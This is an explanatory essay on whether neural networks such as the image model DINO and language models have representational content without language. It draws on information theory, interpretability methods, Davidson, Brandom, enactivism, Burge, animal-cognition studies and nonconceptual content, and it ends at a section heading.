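# Meaning without words in neural networks: content, intentionality and understanding

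## What it means for a network to represent something without words

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of simple numerical units and the weighted connections between them. When the network receives a picture, a chess position or a sentence, each unit takes on a number. These numbers make up the network's internal state, which contains no words. Engineers nevertheless call such states representations and describe them as encoding or standing for things outside the network. Philosophers have long called this supposed property *intentionality*. Dennett and Haugeland's "Intentionality" (1987) defines it as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. The term does not refer here to intending to act. Philosophers, and lately some machine-learning researchers, disagree over whether a pattern of numbers can have intentionality without language, what would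 give it that property, and whether a system with such patterns could understand anything.

### An image network and its cats

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes DINO, an image network trained only on pictures, without labels. In training, one copy of the network learned only to match the output of another copy that was given a differently altered version of the same picture.

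To see how the trained network had arranged its pictures, the researchers used a nearest-neighbour vote. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to run a new picture through the network, find the ten or twenty labelled pictures that produce the most similar internal states, and give the new picture the most common label among them. With a small version of DINO, the vote picked the right label for 78.3 per cent of pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection with a thousand categories, including 118 kinds of dog. The human labels are used only in the vote and are not part of the network, so deleting them would not change any of its states.

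Pictures of cats tend to put DINO into similar states, and pictures of dogs tend to put it into different ones. A state that cat pictures produce may be about cats, or it may merely vary with cats, as the number of rings in a trunk varies with the age of the tree.

### Units, patterns and activation space

Each unit in a network receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The outcome is the unit's activation. Suppose that a network has a layer of just three units, and that pictures of a cat, a dog and a car produce these activations:

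| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Car | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers that specifies a point in *activation space*, which has one dimension per unit. The cat's point lies 0.37 from the dog's and 0.64 from the car's. No single unit stands for "cat". On every unit the cat's value falls between the dog's and the car's, so any threshold that includes the cat also includes the dog or the car. Taken together, the units do separate the cat from the other two. Adding the value of unit 1 to twice the value of unit 3 gives 1.7 for the cat and 1.3 for both the dog and the car.

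In a *distributed representation*, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted this with local representation, in which each thing has its own unit. When a network with distributed representations learns something about one thing, its predictions about similar things change too. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections leading out of the chimpanzee pattern change. The gorilla pattern is similar and shares many of those connections, so the network's predictions about gorillas also shift, without any further rule.

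Real networks are less tidy than the table. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) measured how well single dimensions of DINOv2, DINO's successor, separate one category from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best dimension scored 0.780 for cats and 0.666 for dogs. The cat score is high enough to show that individual dimensions are not meaningless, which the paper emphasizes, but neither dimension is anything like a cat unit or a dog unit. A network with the same architecture that learned from category labels scored 0.807 for cats and 0.758 for dogs, so labels apparently sharpen an arrangement that forms without them.

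### Varying with cats and being about cats

Information theory gives a precise sense to "varies with". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. Let X be what a picture shows and Y the region of activation space that the network's state falls in. If half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, H(X) is one bit. If all the cats fall in one region and all the dogs in another, Y determines X, so H(X|Y) is zero and the mutual information is one bit.

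Aboutness differs from mutual information in at least two ways. First, mutual information is symmetrical. The picture carries exactly as much information about the network's state as the state carries about the picture, yet nobody thinks the picture is about the network. Second, mutual information leaves no room for mistakes. If a second network had the two regions exchanged, so that cats landed where the first network puts dogs, the mutual information would still be one bit. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, illustrate this with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The wearer reaches left for things on the right, although their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Error is impossible by definition on the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information because, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes,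 a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so.

The missing element is *content*, which is what a state is about and is given by the conditions under which the state would be correct or incorrect. Suppose a photograph of a fox on a dark lawn puts DINO into a state in the region where the cat pictures lie. If the content of that state is "cat", the state is incorrect, a case of *misrepresentation*. If the content is "small animal with pointed ears", the state is correct. If the state has no content, it is neither correct nor incorrect, and foxes on dark lawns are just one more thing that causes it. The score of 78.3 per cent does not show which description is right, because it measures how often the vote agrees with human labels. A disagreement is an error by the standard of the labels, but theories that appeal to causes, to functions and to structure give different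 answers about whether the network's own state was in error.

A state with content can also be about something that does not exist, such as Poseidon or phlogiston, to use two of Dennett and Haugeland's examples. Nothing can correlate with Poseidon, so at least some aboutness must be more than a present correlation with its object.

A representation's content is distinct from its *vehicle*, the physical or computational state that carries it. In the table, the cat's vehicle is a triple of numbers. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a direction in activation space and sometimes for a thing in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. This makes it easy to mistake evidence that a network has a separable vehicle for evidence about what the vehicle means. Identifying the vehicle also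 takes some theory, because two photographs of cats produce two different points. The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes that the relations between clusters of points carry the content, rather than the individual points, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry reports.

### Two uses of "representation"

Machine learning researchers use the word "representation" loosely. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) describe the engineering sense as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. Baker and colleagues describe an even looser usage, common in the field, in which any non-constant function of the data represents the data. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Yetman repeats the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that any causal step between a network's input and its output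 now counts as a representation.

Engineers who want to know which encoding makes a task easier don't need a theory of content, so they can reasonably use "representation" in the loose sense. Baker and colleagues explicitly decline to call the stricter notions more correct. Problems arise when people use evidence for a representation in the loose sense in an argument about the strict one. Landau and Keren's example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that large models converge on a shared picture of reality. Its evidence is that different models tend to treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. That result concerns how states are arranged inside the models, and Landau and Keren object that it leaves open what any of those states is about.

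The philosophical sense of "represent" requires that error be possible. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give three conditions drawn from mainstream theories. An activation pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing, if it influences the model's behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and if the model can misrepresent the thing. DINO plainly meets the first condition for cats. The success of the vote doesn't settle whether it meets the second, because researchers take the vote outside the network and nothing inside DINO uses the result. As the fox example shows, whether DINO meets the third depends heavily on what we already take the content of its activations to be.

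Researchers have two main tools for testing such claims. One is a *probe*, a simple model trained to read a property off a network's activations. It is often just a weighted sum with a threshold, and the sum in the table that picked out the cat is a small example. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond doesn't represent it.

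In an *intervention*, researchers change a network's activations and observe the effect on its output. They can silence some units, or they can save activations from one run and insert them into another. For example, a language model given the prompt "The capital of Germany is" may answer "Paris" if researchers insert activations from a prompt about France. This shows that the inserted activations help produce the answer, which no probe can show. It does not show whether they represent the city or merely favour the word "Paris".

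### Original and derived intentionality

Even if some state of DINO has the content "cat", it might have that content only because people interpret it that way. The ink marks in a sentence about Napoleon are about Napoleon only because people use them that way, and philosophers call this aboutness *derived intentionality*. *Original intentionality* is aboutness that a state has without anyone interpreting it.

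Dennett and Haugeland illustrate derived intentionality with a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, and occasionally a worthless slug does too. If the owners move the machine to Panama to accept a local coin of the same size, weight and metal, its workings do not change, but an American quarter now counts as a slug. The owners' purpose determines which coin is right and which is a mistake.

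The same treatment seems to fit DINO. People wrote the labels and read the votes, and a wildlife charity could use the cat region as a fox detector. Philosophers still dispute whether the network's states had any content before anyone used them. John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules, belongs to that dispute. Some philosophers reject the terms of the dispute. Dennett, for example, denied that even human thoughts have original intentionality, and *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that his arguments fail to establish this.

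Having content of either sort requires less than understanding or consciousness does. Yetman's standard examples of representations are states that nobody is aware of having, such as the brain's map of a place or its analysis of a sentence's grammar. He argues that representations partly drive the behaviour of language models, but he takes no position on whether those models understand anything. A state of DINO could be about cats even if DINO had no grasp that cats are alive or hunt mice, and even if it had no experience at all. Accounts of understanding differ over what it requires beyond content, and a finding about a system's content does not show whether the system is conscious.

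### Four readings of "before words"

People who speak of content "before words" may mean any of four things.

Saying that a network represents something without words may mean that its state is not built like a sentence. Timothy van Gelder proposed that a representation is sentence-like if producing it requires producing its parts, a test the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls widely accepted. Writing "John loves Mary", for example, requires writing "John". A distributed pattern for the same fact may contain no pattern for John, even though a suitable procedure could recover one from it. Whether a state is sentence-like need not have a yes-or-no answer. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, argues that modern networks learn a loose way of pairing roles with their occupants (the lover with John, the beloved with Mary), and that roles can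 be more or less independent of their occupants.

"Without words" may mean that the system has no language, as with a rat in a maze or DINO, an image network trained without captions. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), researchers at Meta trained networks with and without captions on the same data, and those without language matched the others on a wide range of visual tests. Some of the tests used questions in words about pictures, so the testing involved language even though the networks' states had formed without it.

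The claim may instead be that a system that does use language is in the state before it produces the word. The state that turns "Berlin" into "Paris" is an example. It comes before the word "Paris", but after a prompt made of words and training on a huge amount of text.

The last possibility is that the language lacks the right word. Pictures that share some blend of outline and texture might map to the same region of activation space, and English might have no word for that blend. No existing word would then express the region's content, if it has any. This is as much a fact about English as about the network, and coining a word would change it.

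An argument can succeed on one of these readings and fail on another. A proof that only language users can have contentful states would show that DINO and the rat have none. It would not show that the state preceding "Paris" lacks content unless it also showed that a language model does not really use language. The Paris experiment, in turn, does not support the claim that DINO's states have content. Having sentence-like representations is also different from using a language. On the language of thought hypothesis, a brain computes over inner sentences, and an animal that has never heard a word might have them.

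## Arguments that content requires language

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that only creatures with a language can think. Many readers were not persuaded, as he recalled in the introduction to *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), so he tried a different argument in "Rational Animals" (1982). His arguments concern *propositional attitudes*, the states that people report with a "that" clause, such as believing that it is raining or being ashamed that one forgot a birthday. Every propositional attitude has content, but a state might have content without being a propositional attitude, and several replies to Davidson depend on this possibility.

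Davidson claimed that a creature has no thoughts unless it has a language, which for him meant above all that it can interpret what others say. He did not think that thoughts are inner speech, or that each thought needs a sentence to express it.

### From belief to language

His main argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitude has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
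3. A creature that has the concept of belief grasps the difference between what it takes to be so and what is so. Davidson calls this having the concept of objective truth.
4. Only a creature that communicates in a language can grasp that difference.
5. Therefore only a creature that communicates in a language has propositional attitudes.

Davidson defends the step from belief to the concept of belief with an example about surprise. In it, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. If he had only stopped believing the coin was there, he would have changed his mind without being surprised. To be surprised, he must also notice that his earlier belief was false, which means having a belief about a belief. Davidson adds that nobody can have a general stock of beliefs without being open to such surprises. So a believer must have the concept of belief and,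 since beliefs can be true or false, must also understand that the world may not be as it seems.

Davidson connects this understanding with language through an analogy. A person bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but not its distance, because triangulating requires a second sighting from another place. Davidson thinks that the idea of an objective world comes from a similar triangle, in which two creatures react to the same object and to each other, with language as the base line between them. To understand what you say about the coin, I have to think about the same coin, and if we disagree I have to accept that one of us is wrong. Davidson admits that he does not know how to show that this is the only way to acquire the concept of objective truth, though he can think of no other. In 2001 he repeated that his considerations were nothing like a proof.

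Davidson argues that a creature cannot have beliefs without having beliefs about beliefs. Critics often accuse him of confusing the two, which is unfair, because he sets out the distinction himself. It comes from Norman Malcolm, the philosopher he was answering, who held that a dog can believe that a cat is up a tree without being aware that it believes this. But Davidson's coin example doesn't establish that having beliefs requires having beliefs about them. It shows only that anyone who is surprised in his demanding sense has a belief about a belief, and not that every believer can be surprised in that sense. An animal that looked for food in one place, found none and went to look elsewhere would also have had its expectation overturned. A state can be incorrect even if its owner is unable to notice the error, so Davidson needs a reason to say that the animal had no belief to begin with.

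Adina Roskies, in *Davidson's Master Argument*, asks what having "the concept of belief" involves and finds no reading on which the argument succeeds. On a demanding reading, a child has the concept only if it passes the false-belief test, for example by predicting that someone will look for a toy where they left it even though another person has since moved it. Most developmental psychologists say that children pass at about four. But two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone denies that they have beliefs, so belief would not require the concept. Some psychologists think that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, in which case the concept would not require language. Other laboratories have had mixed success in repeating the infant results, but Roskies's dilemma does not depend on them, because one of Davidson's premises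 fails either way.

On an undemanding reading, a creature has the concept of belief if it registers that the world can differ from how it took the world to be. For this reading, Roskies uses experiments in which infants see an unexpected outcome. In a well-known one, the psychologist Karen Wynn put a toy behind a screen while infants as young as five months watched, then added a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Similar tests found the same pattern for sums and subtractions with totals up to three. Infants do this more than a year before they have much language, and monkeys also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations. Roskies interprets the longer looking as surprise, which Davidson himself treats as the mark of the concept of belief.

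Davidson could answer that an infant's long look is not surprise in his sense, since the infant might react to a mismatch without thinking of its earlier state as false. This seems right about the experiment, because a program that predicts the next frame of a video and corrects itself when the frame arrives also registers mismatches, and few people would credit it with a concept of belief. But if registering a mismatch and deferring to the senses is not enough for the concept of belief, it is harder to see why a creature needs that concept to have beliefs. *Roskies' reconstruction of Davidson*, a commentary on Roskies's paper, suggests that the concept may matter for reflecting on one's beliefs and justifying one's actions, and not for having beliefs.

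Roskies also considers an intermediate reading, on which a creature must be able to attribute mental states to others. She cites experiments in which subordinate primates approached food only when a dominant male could not see it, which suggests that they kept track of what he saw. But she finds no compelling evidence that animals attribute beliefs as such. Perhaps attributing beliefs does require language. If so, only language users can be interpreters in Davidson's sense, but it would not follow that only interpreters have beliefs.

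Roskies objects to Davidson's triangulation argument by pointing out that two creatures can respond jointly to an object without speaking. For instance, Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and that monkeys that hear a recording climb, look up or scan the ground. Roskies also suspects that the argument is circular. I can compare my view of the coin with yours only if I already take you to be part of a world outside my mind, so meeting you cannot be what first gives me the idea of such a world. Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, concedes more to Davidson but still finds the conclusion too strong. He argues that Davidson's considerations show at best that a thinker must be able to triangulate, not that it must ever have done so.

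Donald Weiss earlier described a case that tests the same point. Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet, lives alone on Earth and has no language. He finds a shiny metal, heats it and tries to hammer it into shape, but it will not bend. He paces, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then jumps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur was surprised, then Arthur has beliefs and can reflect on them. He would have to deny that Arthur was surprised, and the only reason his theory provides for denying it is that Arthur has never talked to anyone.

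### The dog and the oak

Davidson's other argument starts from an example of Malcolm's. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve and barks up into the oak. Malcolm says that anyone watching would naturally report that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, since they may not know that the oak is the oldest. Davidson sees no way to draw such distinctions for the dog. He says it doesn't help to claim only that the dog believes *of that object* that the cat went up it, since the dog must still think of the object in some way. If the dog thinks of it as a tree, it needs a fair number of general beliefs about trees,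 such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. Davidson gives no fixed list, but he holds that a belief is about trees only because of its place in a dense pattern of other beliefs. Most of these must be true, because "too much mistake simply blurs the focus" ("Thought and Talk", quoted in Starzak and Newen's *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*).

Davidson accepts that "the dog thinks the cat is up there" explains the barking and helps to predict what the dog will do next. But he points out that an observer who knew nothing about engineering could explain the path of a heat-seeking missile by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane, and would be wrong. He concedes that dogs resemble people far more than missiles do, and that we often have no better way to explain what dogs do, but he still thinks the explanation attributes more structure than the dog's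 behaviour can support.

This argument combines the claim that nobody can say exactly what the dog believes with the claim that the dog believes nothing. The philosopher Stephen Stich, whom Starzak and Newen contrast with Davidson, accepted only the first. On Stich's view, an animal might have beliefs in a much smaller web than ours, and we could not translate them because we do not share its background. English may have no word for the way a dog picks out the oak, but that only limits our ability to translate its beliefs. To show that the dog has no beliefs, Davidson has to show that a small web fixes no content at all, and his examples do not show this. A small child who has never thought about whether trees burn can still believe that the cat is up the tree.

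Starzak and Newen accept that one bark is not enough evidence to attribute a belief to a dog. They propose a test based on how flexibly an animal can respond to information, rather than on an English "that" clause. An ant that smells oleic acid on a dead nestmate carries it out of the nest, and anyone who knows what the ant has smelled can predict what it will do. A piping plover that sees a predator near its nest pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away. The plover can learn which people are harmless, but once it has classified something as a predator, it has only one response. A belief, by contrast, can lead to different actions. A person who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach for a tan or stay indoors to avoid skin cancer, depending on what else they believe and want. Starzak and Newen therefore characterise beliefs as states that are not tied to any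 particular response and can combine with other information and different motives. Both features come in degrees, so a state can be more or less like a belief.

Birds that store food may come closer to meeting this test. Ruhr University Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) describes birds that hide worms, which they prefer, and peanuts, which keep longer. They search for the worms first if they get hungry within hours, but go to the peanuts once enough time has passed for worms to spoil. They also move their food if a rival watched them hide it. Starzak attributes this to beliefs about where each food is and whether the worms are still edible. A fixed rule to switch foods after a certain interval would explain the move to peanuts equally well, so the argument for beliefs depends on how many such adjustments one bird makes. But the behavior suggests that the birds use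 the same stored information about a hiding place for several purposes.

In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez agrees with Davidson that a creature needs language to think about its own thoughts, but denies that it must think about its thoughts in order to have any. He identifies the content of an animal's belief by asking how the world would have to be for the resulting action to satisfy the animal's desire. The dog's belief is correct if barking up that tree is a way to get at that cat. On this account, as Starzak and Newen describe it, animal thought has a picture-like or map-like format and does not permit logical inference. In a related argument, Kaufmann's *Evolutionarily primitive social entities* (2026) accepts that concepts and language depend on each other, and concludes that chimpanzees that take different roles in a group hunt have intentions with *nonconceptual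 content*, which a subject's state can have even if the subject lacks the concepts needed to specify it. Kaufmann admits that it is very controversial whether the chimpanzees collaborate or each simply pursues the same monkey.

Hans-Johann Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, defends an intermediate position. He is unconvinced that belief requires the concept of belief, but thinks the arguments from the dog and the oak show something about the limits of thought without language. On his view, animals can have simple thoughts, but people report those thoughts using words like "tree", whose connections go well beyond anything in the animal's life. The example of the oak seems unable to establish much more than this.

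### Parrots, thermostats and reasons

Other philosophers start from what it takes to apply a concept. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Wilfrid Sellars argued that to describe someone as knowing something is to place them in a "space of reasons", in which people justify what they say. Robert Brandom developed the idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994), arguing that responding reliably to something is not enough to apply a concept to it. His standard example is a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, which may be as reliable as a child who says the same words in the same circumstances. A thermostat also responds reliably, and so does a piece of iron, which rusts in wet places and not in dry ones without applying the concept "wet".

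According to Brandom, the child understands how "red" bears on other claims, and the parrot does not. A child who says that the ball is red commits herself to its being coloured and rules out its being green all over. If someone objects that the light in the room is red, she may have to withdraw the claim. Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which speakers track what each of them is committed to and what each is entitled to claim. A response has conceptual content because of its position in this game of giving and asking for reasons. Since moves in the game are right or wrong only because participants treat them that way, a creature outside the practice has no concepts.

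This explains well why reliable response is not enough, but it is less clear whether only a linguistic community can supply what is missing. A rat that learns that a tone predicts a shock, and then that a light predicts the tone, may become wary of the light. The rat has never asked anyone for a reason, yet its states bear on one another, while the parrot's squawk bears on nothing. Brandom would reply that the rat's transitions are only causes, and that nothing makes one of them a mistake. His argument therefore depends on the claim that standards of correctness come from social practice, and there are rival accounts of their source. Even if Brandom is right about concepts, his conclusion covers all content only if all content is conceptual. John McDowell draws on Sellars to argue that even perception is conceptual, while defenders of nonconceptual content deny it.

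### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reach a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. They are enactivists, who explain simple forms of cognition as skilled interaction with an environment rather than the construction of an inner model. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) they argue that a state has content only if the world has to be a certain way for the state to be true or accurate. Scientists find that brain states covary with the world, but covariation alone doesn't set such a condition. For example, a cell may fire when an edge appears without its firing being true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Hutto and Myin use the term "hard problem of content" for the problem of explaining, in terms natural science can accept, how covariation could give rise to content.

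Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, illustrate why content is hard to explain. Selective response isn't enough for representation, though neuroscientists often say that a cell represents whatever it selectively responds to. Skin responds selectively to sunshine by getting darker, and nobody says that a tan represents the weather. A satisfactory theory has to allow for error and assign definite contents to definite states, without using meaning, reference or truth in the explanation. They list approaches based on innate concepts, biological functions and conscious experience, and report the anti-representationalist complaint that every attempt so far has assumed what it was meant to explain. They start from a minimal account, on which the contents of brain states are mathematical. They argue that, given a mathematical theory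 of how organisms maintain themselves, even this account justifies appealing to the robust kind of content that aboutness involves.

Hutto and Myin think a hunting spider is directed at its prey without representing the prey as being any particular way, so they do not conclude that animals are mere machines. In their view, content appears only when creatures take part in shared practices with public symbols, in which others can correct what they say. They therefore attribute content to human thought about the stock market or the day after tomorrow, but not to the skills an infant uses to reach for a cup.

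Those who argue that content requires language are right that covariation is not content, as the difference between carrying information about cats and being about cats showed. But the claim that only language could supply what covariation lacks is much stronger. Defenders of teleosemantics believe that a state's function, what it is supposed to indicate or guide, can supply it instead. The view that content requires language also has trouble explaining how linguistic practices began. The first people to correct one another's use of a sound either meant something by the correction or were simply disposed to frown at some uses and smile at others. If they meant something, content came before the practice. If their dispositions were enough to create standards of correctness, it is not obvious why only dispositions involving public symbols could do so.

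### Perception without language

Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) gives the most detailed argument that representing an objective world requires neither concepts nor language. According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge takes his theory of perception from vision science. Many different scenes can produce the same flat pattern of light at the eye. For example, a small near object and a large distant one can cast the same image. The visual system selects one of the possible scenes through automatic processes that the animal neither performs nor knows about.

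The result, in many animals, is *perceptual constancy*. An animal can see a surface as the same colour as the light changes, or an object as the same size as it moves away, even though the stimulation of the eye changes. Burge holds that constancy separates perception from mere sensitivity to light, which an amoeba has. He argues that a biologist can explain the amoeba's movement by mentioning only the light that reaches it. But to explain constancy, or an illusion such as the Ames room, which makes people look like giants or dwarfs, a psychologist has to say what size the visual system represents an object as having and whether the object has that size. Such states have conditions of accuracy, so they have content by the definition used here.

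Burge accuses Davidson, along with Strawson, Evans and Quine, of "hyper-intellectualizing" perception. They assume that an individual can represent an objective world only if the individual can also represent what makes it objective, such as the difference between appearance and reality. Burge replies that vision works in much the same way in most mammals, few of which could have any such idea. A visual system operates according to principles without representing them, just as the solar system follows Kepler's laws without representing them.

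Burge's reply weakens the general claim that content requires language more than it weakens Davidson's own conclusion, which is about belief. Burge holds that perceptual states pick out a particular thing and attribute a property to it, but that they are not propositional and are not beliefs. Davidson could therefore accept everything Burge says about constancy and still maintain that a dog has no beliefs. But he could not maintain that a creature must grasp the idea of objective truth before any of its states can be accurate or inaccurate, and a state only has to be capable of accuracy or inaccuracy to have content.

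Hutto and Myin would say that a psychologist's talk of "representing size" is a convenient description of a process that has no content. Burge answers that the science cannot do without such talk, which is a claim about how well rival explanations would do. Lauren Olin, in *Burge on perception and sensation* (2016), doubts that he has established his boundary between perception and sensation, despite his command of the research. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls his criticism of Davidson and the others "devastating", but objects that he relies too heavily on vision and separates perception too sharply from thought. None of these objections restores the role that Davidson gave to language.

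### People who have lost language, and animals that never had it

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. Xie and Alanwar report that arithmetic, algebra and reasoning about other people's minds survive even in severe cases. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. All three had severe difficulty with grammar but could still do sums whose answer depends on the order of the numbers or the position of brackets.

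Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024) combine such cases with brain imaging in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. In the imaging studies, researchers first locate a volunteer's language areas by comparing brain activity when the volunteer reads sentences and when they read nonsense words. The volunteer then does arithmetic, logic problems or another demanding task. The language areas respond strongly to sentences but little or not at all to most of the other tasks. So adults do not generally reason with the system they use for speech.

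This evidence counts against the idea that thinking is silent talking, but it counts very little against Davidson, because he rejected that idea too. Nearly all the people in the aphasia studies learned a language as children and used it for decades before their injury. They may have acquired the concept of objective truth in conversation and kept it after losing the words. Brandom could likewise say that they learned to reason by joining the practice. The volunteers in the imaging studies still have language, so neither method can show what someone who never had a language could think.

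According to Xie and Alanwar, deaf children at a newly expanded school in Nicaragua turned home-made sign systems into a structured language within two cohorts. Adults who had learned only its early form as children did worse on false-belief tests than users of the later form. This supports a link between language and a mature concept of belief. But nobody supposes these adults had fewer beliefs about where they lived or what they ate, so the finding also counts against the claim that having beliefs requires a concept of belief.

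Studies of animals that never had language avoid the problem of earlier learning. Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland (1964) rewarded pigeons for pecking when a photograph contained a person. The people in the more than 1,200 photographs were often partly hidden and appeared in varied settings, but the pigeons learned to sort even pictures they had not seen before. David Freedman and colleagues (2001) trained monkeys to classify computer-made blends of cats and dogs. The monkeys were right about 90 per cent of the time even when a picture was only slightly more cat than dog, and cells in the front of their brains responded more to the category than to the animal's exact appearance.

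These experiments show that an animal can learn a complicated visual category without a word for it, but not that the animal thinks "that is a cat". Davidson explicitly allowed that a creature without thoughts could distinguish colours and shapes, learn from experience and generalise to new cases, and Brandom's parrot generalises too. The constancies and the food-storing birds are stronger evidence than the pigeons, because the stimulus and the trained response explain less of the behaviour.

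### Consequences for networks

If Davidson is right, DINO, the image network trained without labels, has no beliefs about cats or anything else, because it has never interpreted anybody. The case of a language model is less clear. In "Rational Animals" Davidson left open whether anything except their origin prevents computers from being rational. A model trained on text does very well on the test that Malcolm's dog failed, since the model will say that trees grow, need water, have leaves and burn. Its answers have the dense pattern that Davidson required, at least on the surface. But a text-only model lacks the third corner of the triangle, an object to which it and a speaker both respond. A model that discusses a photograph with a user comes closer to having one. Even then, writing "I was mistaken" would not show that the model grasps the difference between belief and truth, because it could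 have learned the sentence as a suitable reply.

On Brandom's account, DINO, like the thermostat, has no concepts. A language model, unlike a parrot, makes inferences in words and gives reasons when asked. To count as having concepts, it would also have to undertake commitments, so that a contradiction would be its own failure and not just a defect its users noticed. The fluency of its answers doesn't show whether it undertakes such commitments.

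On Hutto and Myin's argument, DINO has states that covary with cats but have no content. By the same argument, a language model's states don't automatically have content either. The model learns from text written by people who take part in contentful practices, but covarying with their sentences is not enough for content. Hutto and Myin would have to say whether a model joins those practices when it and its users exchange messages and correct each other.

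On Burge's view, DINO would not need language to have perceptual content. Whether it has such content would depend on whether explaining its behaviour requires the kind of explanation psychologists give, in terms of what it gets right and wrong about a scene. DINO learned to give matching outputs for differently altered versions of one picture. This looks a little like constancy, but ignoring a change in an image is not the same as representing an object's size or colour. Burge also treats perception as a capacity of whole animals that eat, navigate and avoid danger. A text-only language model has no senses, so any content it has must come from something other than perception as Burge describes it.

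## Content without concepts in distributed patterns

Tyler Burge's claim that an animal can see a surface's colour without having any concept of colour belongs to a wider debate about nonconceptual content, an idea Gareth Evans introduced in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). A state has nonconceptual content if the subject could be in that state without having the concepts needed to specify its content, even if she does have them. A paint chemist may have a concept for every red on a wall, and her experience of the wall could still have nonconceptual content.

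Suppose a woman believes that her car is in the driveway. A physicist could describe the same state of affairs in terms of particles, but that would be a bad report of her belief, because she does not think of the car that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) uses this example to introduce the "conceptual constraint", which says that a specification of what someone believes should use only concepts that the person has. The constraint follows from two assumptions, that a specification of content should be faithful to how the subject apprehends the world and that how the subject apprehends the world depends on the subject's concepts. Defenders of nonconceptual content usually accept the first and deny the second.

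How much content is nonconceptual depends on what it takes to have a concept. On the least demanding view, anything that can tell cats from other things has the concept "cat". DINO might then have it, and there would be little nonconceptual content. On the most demanding view, having a concept requires being able to justify the judgements one makes with it. If only language users can do that, any content in the states of infants, animals or image networks is nonconceptual. Evans's standard lies between these two.

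### Two claims about perception

In *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, Heck (2000) distinguished two things that "perception is nonconceptual" can mean. The *state view* is about what a subject needs in order to be in a perceptual state, and holds that someone can see a cloth as magenta without having the concept of magenta. The *content view* holds that perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content, somewhat as a photograph and its caption do. The state view allows perceptions and beliefs to have the same kind of content. The person who sees the magenta cloth might be in a state with exactly the same content as her friend's belief that the cloth is magenta, although only the friend needs the concept to be in her state.

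The difference matters because of an argument in John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994). People give the way things look as their reason for believing things, and McDowell holds that only a state with conceptual content can be a reason. This is a problem for the content view, but not obviously for the state view, since a person could come to believe exactly what she sees. Heck defends the content view by denying McDowell's premise, arguing that a belief can be rationally related to a perception with a different kind of content.

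José Luis Bermúdez doubts that anyone can hold the state view without also holding that perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. If they had the same kind, it would be hard to explain why beliefs depend on the subject's concepts but perceptions do not. *Yes, We Can* argues for a similar conclusion by redefining a nonconceptual state as one a subject can be in without *exercising* the relevant concepts, even if the subject has them.

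The state view is trivial when applied to a network. If DINO has no concepts and its states have content, the view is true of those states by definition. The content view is a claim about how the content is organised, so showing that DINO lacks concepts is not enough to establish it.

### More shades than concepts

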